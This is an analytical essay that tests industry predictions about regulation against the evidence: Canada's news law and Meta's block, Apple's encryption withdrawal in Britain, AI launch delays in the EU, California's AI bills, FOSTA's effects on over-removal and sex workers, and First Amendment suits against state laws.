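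Canada's Online News Act of 2023 copied the Australian idea, and this time Meta's block on news lasted. Early traffic data reported by Reuters showed no fall in Canadians' use of Facebook, but the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found after a year that engagement with publishers' posts on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by 85%. Meta had made the same threat in May 2023 over a similar bill in California, which never became law.

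Google settled in November 2023. It pays Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year, and in return its search engine is exempt from the act for five years. Under the government's draft regulations it would have paid about C$172 million a year, so the threat probably saved Google money.

Meta says its position differs from Google's. *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) reports that Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told a parliamentary committee that Google collects material from news sites, while publishers choose to post on Facebook. That is a fair point about who benefits, but the difference also made Meta's threat easier to carry out than Google's, because a search engine gets worse when it can't find news.

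People who judge the Canadian law by Google's payments call it a success. Kint (2026), who runs a trade body for publishers, argues that the money refutes every argument that news bargaining would fail. But the culture minister, Marc Miller, said that this act and another on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped" (howardalaw, 2026, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*).

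Meta may yet get an exemption for less than Google paid. Politico reported that Meta had offered to end the block, pursue commercial deals with publishers and fund two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes Google's money, in exchange for an exemption from the act. The proposal was part of Canada's trade negotiations with the United States, which collapsed in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). In November Curran told Politico she hoped the trade talks would bring news back by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, thinks her statement was a pressure tactic.

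Unifor, a union that represents media workers, has written to Miller to oppose the deal (Unifor, *Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). The president of Torstar, which owns the Toronto Star, told Osman and Patriquin that Google's money would probably disappear if Canada significantly changed the law. Google would have grounds to ask for Meta's terms. Meta did block news, as it had warned, and the block has outlasted the government that passed the law.

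### Apple's encryption feature in Britain

Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the keys to a user's iCloud data only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even under a court order. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered the company to keep the ability to read users' iCloud data. Disclosing such an order can bring criminal penalties (JURIST, *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*, 2025), so Apple couldn't have publicly threatened to withdraw the feature. On 21 February it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain.

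Apple lists ten kinds of data that lost the option of this protection, including backups, photos and notes. Another fifteen, such as passwords and health records, are still encrypted so that only the user can read them, and so are iMessage and FaceTime. Apple couldn't switch the feature off for people who already had it, and said it would give them a period to do so themselves.

Leaving usually deprives a government of something it wants, but the British government wanted access to data, and Apple's withdrawal gave it access to much of what new British users store. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple in effect appears to have complied. Apple did avoid building a way into a system used worldwide, which would have been a much larger concession and a precedent for other governments.

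The dispute continues. In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data, but that autumn Britain issued a second order, limited to British users. Apple filed a new legal complaint in July 2026, according to *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026). In November a tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had served Apple with a notice, and it will consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice was lawful.

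### AI products that reached Europe late

In London in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the act, called this blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. OpenAI had also been lobbying against treating all general-purpose models as high-risk. The final law didn't, so Altman's condition was never fully tested.

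No major AI developer has left the EU since then, but several have kept products back. These are some of the best-known cases from 2023 to 2025:

| Product | Release in the US | Release in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
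| Google's AI summaries in search | May 2024 | March 2025, in some countries | 10 months |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | The licence excludes developers based in the EU | Withheld |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

European users got some products later, and most of the delays lasted less than a year. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can't have directly caused these delays, because the duties began only in August 2025. Ireland's privacy regulator, acting under the GDPR, delayed Bard and Meta's assistant. Apple blamed its delays on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to competitors.

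The delays also don't match the wording of the law very closely. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, yet Bard and Claude were available there from the start, while Sora arrived late in Britain too. A delay may also benefit users. Google gave Bard's users more information and more control over their data before launching it in the EU.

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes one way to comply with its AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it, along with about 20 smaller companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went further than the act itself. Refusing to sign is a much smaller step than leaving the EU market, since the act's duties apply to Meta either way.

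OpenAI first warned about the AI Act and later recommended its code. OpenAI (2025) told Newsom that it was the first American AI company to announce it would sign the code, and urged California to align its rules with such standards.

### The predicted exodus from California

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would harm AI development in California and drive people away. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Y Combinator and its start-ups said it could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (quoted in Geek News Central, 2024). OpenAI predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". An earlier letter from Andreessen Horowitz forecast a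 "chilling effect" on AI investment and expansion, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024).

Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill covered any company that served Californians, wherever it was based (Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). He was right that relocating a headquarters would not have exempted a developer. It could have escaped the bill only by refusing to serve the roughly 39 million people in its home state, including much of its own industry. Wiener also recalled hearing in 2018 that everyone would leave if California passed its privacy act, but that exodus did not happen.

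Representative Zoe Lofgren made a more careful prediction in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California, and pointed out that Meta was already withholding models in Europe. The prediction about incorporation is weak because most American start-ups already incorporate in Delaware. Withholding models is more plausible, as the European cases show, though a company loses more by doing it at home.

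Nobody can test these predictions directly, because SB 1047 never took effect. The closest substitute is SB 53, a much weaker law in force since January 2026. Its record can show whether a light safety law drives companies away, but it is weak evidence of what a strict one would do.

So far the money has moved towards California. Axios (2026) gives the state's share of American venture capital:

| Year | Share of money invested | Share of deals |
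|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47.2% | 32.5% |
| 2023 | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| 2024 | 54.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 62% | 31.5% |

Much of the rise in money came from giant rounds for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the share of deals, which has hardly changed, better shows where ordinary start-ups are. Nearly all of this period came before SB 53. Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026) cites PitchBook figures showing that Californian companies had raised about $366 billion that year by August, more than three times as much as companies in the other 49 states combined.

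Very young companies are a more sensitive test because they can choose where to settle. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* reports that the money California start-ups raised before their first formal funding round rose from $1.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.5 billion a year later. The San Francisco Bay Area, where funding rose 64%, accounted for all of the growth, so funding in the rest of the state must have fallen sharply. SB 53 applies throughout California, so it can't explain a gap between its regions.

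New York gained on one measure. In 2026, newer venture firms closed more funds there than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years, according to *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026). That figure counts investors' funds, not the companies they back, and the headline attributes the shift to AI's dominance in San Francisco. New York's RAISE Act also closely resembles SB 53, so avoiding such a law would be a poor reason to move there.

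Some well-known people and companies have left California for reasons other than AI rules. Fortune (2026) links billionaires' departures to a proposed tax on billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, and blamed a law about schools and transgender pupils. A month later he supported SB 1047.

Funding records show where a company has its headquarters, but its engineers may live elsewhere. OpenAI's prediction was about people, so testing it would require counts of AI jobs by state before and after SB 53. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index gives a baseline for 2024, when California had 15.7% of American job advertisements for AI skills and Texas had 8.8%. If California's share falls well below that by the end of 2027 while Texas's rises, the prediction will look more accurate than it does now.

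There is therefore no sign that SB 53 has driven companies or investors out, though the AI boom could hide a small effect. A boom can also make a law look harmful when it isn't. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway, which many people would have blamed on the law if he had signed it.

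Talk of leaving came up again in September 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving out of California if officials blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Attorney General Rob Bonta let the restructuring proceed that October and announced that the company had committed to staying in California. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

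## The claim that rules suppress lawful speech and harm the people they protect

Opponents of rules for online platforms predict that a platform facing penalties for what its users write will delete lawful posts to be safe, which lawyers call over-removal. They often add that the rule will leave the people it was meant to protect worse off. This is Hirschman's perversity argument, usually known as backfire.

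A site that has to pay for leaving illegal posts up has a financial reason to delete lawful ones too. Suppose a post earns a site 10 cents, and leaving an illegal post up costs it $1,000 on average. The site saves money by deleting every post with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being illegal, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 posts at that threshold are lawful. The site doesn't bear the loss to the people who wrote them. Checking each post would prevent many of these mistakes, but a check usually costs more than the 10 cents the post earns.

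A rule backfires only if it takes away something that kept people safe or pushes them somewhere more dangerous, and the resulting harm exceeds the good the rule does.

### FOSTA and the closure of Craigslist's personals

Congress has rarely narrowed Section 230, so the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018 is the best test of both predictions. It removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly assist, support or facilitate sex trafficking (commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or anyone under 18). It also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the case involves the prostitution of five or more people or reckless disregard of sex trafficking.

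The American Civil Liberties Union (2017) opposed the Senate's version of the bill in a letter to senators. It objected that courts interpret standards of intent inconsistently, and predicted that online providers "will overreact out of fear of liability" and take down material unrelated to trafficking. Other opponents predicted that closing websites would push sex workers onto the streets, where they couldn't screen their clients.

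The industry split over the Senate bill. Oracle, IBM, Hewlett Packard and Disney already supported it, according to the advocacy group C-Fam. The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and other large platforms, dropped its opposition in early November 2017, according to *Data Sheet—Mark Zuckerberg’s Arguments Are Wearing Thin* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2017). The technology blog Techdirt complained in *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites Threatened By SESTA?* (2017) that supporters could now say "tech" backed a bill that would cause huge problems for small sites. A large platform can afford moderators and lawyers, so its support for a liability rule is weak evidence of how the rule would affect a small forum.

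The Senate passed FOSTA 97 to 2 on 21 March 2018. Two days later, before the president had signed it, Craigslist closed the personal ads on its American site. It said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services, according to KQED's *Craigslist Shuts Down Personals Section After Congress Passes Bill on Trafficking*. The personals stayed open in other countries. In the same week Reddit banned users from arranging paid sexual services, but the new rule also covered guns, drugs and stolen goods, so FOSTA was probably not its only cause.

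Craigslist removed lawful ads along with illegal ones, as the ACLU had predicted. Many of the ads were for prostitution, which is illegal in nearly all of the United States, but people looking for a date lost the section too. Nobody has counted how many of the ads were lawful, and one site's decision doesn't show how common this response was.

Some of the fear came from a broad reading of the law that a court later rejected. In July 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld FOSTA but narrowed it (Kokotakis, *DC Circuit Court Upholds but Narrows FOSTA*, 2023). In *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023), Woodhull Freedom Foundation, one of the losing plaintiffs, welcomed the court's statement that the crime FOSTA created does not cover speech that argues for legalising prostitution or educates people about it, an assurance sites had lacked for five years.

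### Where the sex ads went

In July 2018 Representative Ann Wagner, who sponsored the House bill, said that "nearly 90 percent" of the online sex trafficking business had shut down. Brown (2018), in *Surprise! The Ban on Digital Sex Ads Didn't Work*, describes how the Washington Post checked this claim. Wagner's office had counted all sex ads worldwide, not trafficking specifically. Daily ads fell from about 105,000 when the Senate passed the bill to 19,456 on 17 April, a drop of about 82%, but by 11 August they were back to almost 75% of the earlier level.

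The steepest fall came after 6 April, when federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads. They used older statutes, and FOSTA became law five days later. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that the two events were too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

Many site operators moved their servers and domain names abroad, mainly to Europe, and no single site replaced Backpage. Investigators then found it harder to gather tips and evidence. Advertisers had similarly moved to Backpage in 2010, when Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general.

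By March 2021, prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal charge once. No court had ordered compensation for victims under it, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new and that racketeering and money laundering charges already worked well. That supports the argument that existing law was enough, at least for federal prosecutors. GAO's Gretta Goodwin said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years, and noted that it allows longer sentences.

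### Did FOSTA make sex workers less safe?

The most careful study of the closures is *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022). Every American city lost Backpage and the Craigslist personals at about the same time, so the study compared cities where people had posted many sex ads on them with cities where they had posted few. By the seventh month, each ad lost from the two sites had led to 0.73 new ads elsewhere, about three-quarters of them on foreign sites.

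The study found no statistically significant effect on trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women, using between 138 and 147 cities for each measure. The estimates are too imprecise to be evidence against either side. The published standard errors imply that the study could not have ruled out a rise or fall of nearly a fifth in killings of women, or of about a quarter in recorded trafficking cases.

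Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist’s Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, studied the years when Craigslist opened its erotic section in one city after another. According to Zeng and colleagues, they found that the section cut killings of women by 10% to 17%. Reversing such a drop would raise killings by about 11% to 20%, and the 2022 study would probably have missed a rise of that size. That study's comparison would also miss any harm that fell equally on every city.

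Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of FOSTA, adds that figures on homicide and rape leave out male sex workers and many other harms, such as lost income (Goldman 2022, *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*).

Surveys of sex workers do report harm:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking//Hustling, 2020 | 98 people, found through social media and activist networks | 73% felt less economically stable, and 33.8% reported more violence from clients |
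| COYOTE RI, 2022 | Sex workers, four years after the law | 39% experienced more assault, and 11% had to work on the streets |

The first survey appeared in Hacking//Hustling's *Erased* (2020), though the figures given here come from Shah's *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future (2025) reports the second. Activists ran both surveys, and people hurt by the closures were more likely to hear about the surveys and respond. Neither survey had a comparison group. But the Hacking//Hustling project also interviewed street-based workers, and The Daily Dot reports that most of them described no direct effect on their work or safety. One would expect them to differ from the survey respondents in this way if losing the websites caused the harm.

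The prediction that rules would harm the people they were meant to protect is plausible for people who worked online, but the evidence isn't enough to determine how many were hurt or how badly. In December 2024, Senator Warren and colleagues were still asking federal agencies to study the question (Warren, 2024).

*Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, an early conference draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, found a benefit using prices on a site where customers review escorts. Prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to older groups, which the researchers interpret as a sign that fewer minors were for sale. But the site's youngest category is 18 to 24, and reviewers guessed the ages. Prices could also have risen because young adults wanted more money for a riskier job. The larger review site had blocked American users that April, so the customers writing reviews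 may have changed too.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters had expected the law to help victims in court. In its 2018 *Press Statement*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation said lawmakers had "untied prosecutors' hands". Seven years later, in *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, the group conceded that the law had not achieved its aims. It knew of only one company that victims had successfully sued under the law, the software firm Salesforce, over its work for Backpage.

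It blames the technology companies, which asked for wording that ties a victim's civil claim to the federal trafficking crime. The industry said this would give everyone a single definition of trafficking. Courts then interpreted the wording as requiring victims to show that the website itself had broken criminal law. In August 2025 an appeals court ruled that Twitter was immune from a boy's trafficking claims even though the company had reviewed sexual videos of him and left them up.

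This is a fair account of why the lawsuits failed, and it casts doubt on the Internet Association's reversal, since the association supported the bill only ["as amended"]. But it doesn't disprove the prediction about over-removal. FOSTA frightened Craigslist and gave victims very little they could use in court. The group behind this account wants Congress to repeal Section 230 or radically reform it, and wider liability would give sites a stronger reason to delete lawful posts.

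### YouTube and the EU copyright directive

The European Union's copyright directive raised the same fear in 2018. Its Article 13, later Article 17, made large platforms directly responsible for copyright material that users upload without permission. That October, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told creators that platforms might have to accept uploads from only a few large companies, because smaller creators would be too risky to host.

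The EU changed the directive's text before adopting it in 2019. Platforms avoid liability if they make their best efforts to get licences and block works that rights holders have identified. They must not block lawful uploads such as quotations and parodies, and young, small services have lighter duties. Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike down the filtering rules. In 2022 the court upheld them, but said a filter that can't adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

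YouTube did not shut out small European creators, so the prediction failed for the law the EU adopted. It can't be tested for the draft Wojcicki was criticising. Opponents of the bill can fairly point out that her campaign may have helped produce the safeguards in the final law.

Filters do make mistakes. YouTube reported that its copyright system, Content ID, made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won 60% of the disputes, or about 2.2 million. Most claims redirect advertising money and leave the video up. These figures are global, and YouTube has used Content ID since 2007, so they measure filtering errors, not the effect of Article 17. Most EU countries also missed the June 2021 deadline to put the directive into national law, which makes a clean before-and-after comparison difficult.

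### Apple's security warning

Apple argued that the Digital Markets Act would harm the people it was meant to protect. The act requires Apple to let Europeans install iPhone apps from outside its App Store. In January 2024, when Apple announced how it would comply, it warned that the change would open new routes for malware, fraud and harmful content. The first alternative stores opened that spring.

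The warning about content was correct by Apple's own standard. In February 2025 an alternative store began offering a pornography app, which Apple does not allow in the App Store. Whether that is a harm depends on whether adults should be able to install such an app.

There is much less evidence about malware. No large outbreak on iPhones had been traced to the alternative stores by the end of 2025, and nobody seems to have published infection rates that would allow a comparison of European and American iPhones. Google reported in 2025 that it found over 50 times more malware in Android apps from the open internet than in those from its own store. Google has an interest in that result. It is also a poor guide to Europe's iPhones, because Apple still scans every app before an alternative store can distribute it. The law also lets Apple take proportionate measures to protect the device.

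Apple's App Store also has fraud. In February 2024 the password manager LastPass warned customers about an imitation of its app there. A fair test of Apple's prediction about security would therefore count only the additional fraud that alternative stores bring. So far the prediction is untested, and few people use those stores, so a low number of incidents would not show that they are safe.

### Taking the argument to court

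In American courts, opponents of a rule argue that it violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has brought many of these cases. It usually asks first for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops the state from enforcing a law while the case continues. The judge considers whether NetChoice is likely to win and whether it is likely to suffer lasting harm without the order, and weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

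The table shows where eleven of its best-known suits over children's use of social media and other sites stood at the end of 2025, when appeals were pending in most of them.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Laws |
|---|---|
| A trial judge had permanently blocked the law | Arkansas, Louisiana, Ohio |
| A temporary order blocked all or part of the law | California (design rules), Georgia, Texas, Utah |
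| The state could enforce all or most of the law while the case continued | California (addictive feeds), Florida, Mississippi, Tennessee |

NetChoice had at some point obtained court orders against ten of the eleven laws, in whole or in part, but had won a final judgment from a trial judge against only three. In Florida and Mississippi, trial judges blocked the laws, but appeals courts then let the states enforce them.

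A challenger with a strong case can also lose a bid for a temporary order. In August 2025 the Supreme Court refused to block Mississippi's law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it at that stage.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings, one for NetChoice and one against it, and sent the cases back. Because NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, the lower courts had to determine everything the laws covered and compare the unconstitutional applications with the rest. They had looked mainly at feeds such as Facebook's, but the laws might also apply to direct messages or online marketplaces.

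Five justices joined guidance saying that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges posts according to its own standards, and that a state can't interfere merely to improve the balance of views. They didn't decide whether this applies to a feed that responds only to what each user does. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it would matter if a company let an AI system decide which posts were hateful.

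The pornography industry lost *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. A trial judge temporarily blocked the law in 2023, the day before it was due to take effect, but an appeals court lifted the block on the age checks. The Supreme Court upheld them by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that children have no right to such material and that the burden on adults is incidental, so the state had to meet a less demanding test than it would for a direct ban.

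### Suits against AI laws

Companies and individuals have brought such claims against state AI laws. California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and the maker of a parody video that cloned Kamala Harris's voice sued. Elon Musk's company X later joined the litigation. In October 2024, a judge temporarily blocked the law against distributing deceptive election material, and in August 2025 struck it down for violating the First Amendment. The same judge struck down the other law, which required platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with Section 230.

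Musk's AI company xAI has challenged two more laws. In December 2025 it sued over a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets. A judge refused to block the law temporarily in March 2026. In April xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 law on high-risk systems, arguing that the state was trying to control what xAI's Grok chatbot says. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, but Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, so the outcome is not evidence for or against the First Amendment claim.

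So far, the argument seems strongest against laws that restrict what people may publish. Its success against laws that require disclosure is harder to predict. In 2024 an appeals court found that X was likely to win against a California law requiring platforms to report how they define hate speech and disinformation, and the state settled. A report on how a developer tested its model for weapons risks is much more factual than a position on hate speech, so SB 53's duties should be easier to defend. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as anyone's speech, and the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to decide that question.

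### Would AI safety rules backfire on open models?

Critics of SB 1047 combined both predictions. They said that developers who might be liable for what strangers did with their models would stop publishing the weights, which would make AI less safe. Outside researchers can study open models in ways that closed models don't allow, and a hospital or small security firm can run an open model cheaply on its own computers.

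The first part follows the same logic as over-removal. A developer that gives a model away earns little from each user directly, so even a small chance of a large penalty could outweigh the benefit of releasing it. The second part is more doubtful, because withholding a model also keeps it from attackers, and anyone who downloads a model can cheaply train away its safeguards. British investigators found attackers using open models in the autumn of 2026. Whether fewer open models would make people safer depends on whether defenders or attackers rely on them more, and on how easily each group could switch to foreign models.

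No law has yet tested how liability would affect companies' willingness to publish model weights. SB 1047 never took effect, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act makes a developer generally liable for what others do with its published weights. The EU also excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. In August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Amazon, whose revenue is far above SB 53's threshold, published Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 comparison. These releases suggest that light duties don't stop large companies from publishing weights.

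A useful test would need a law that imposes such liability on some developers but not others. Researchers could then compare how often each group published weights over the next two years. To test the claim about safety, they would also need counts of the attacks that used open models and the flaws that defenders found with them, and nobody regularly publishes either.
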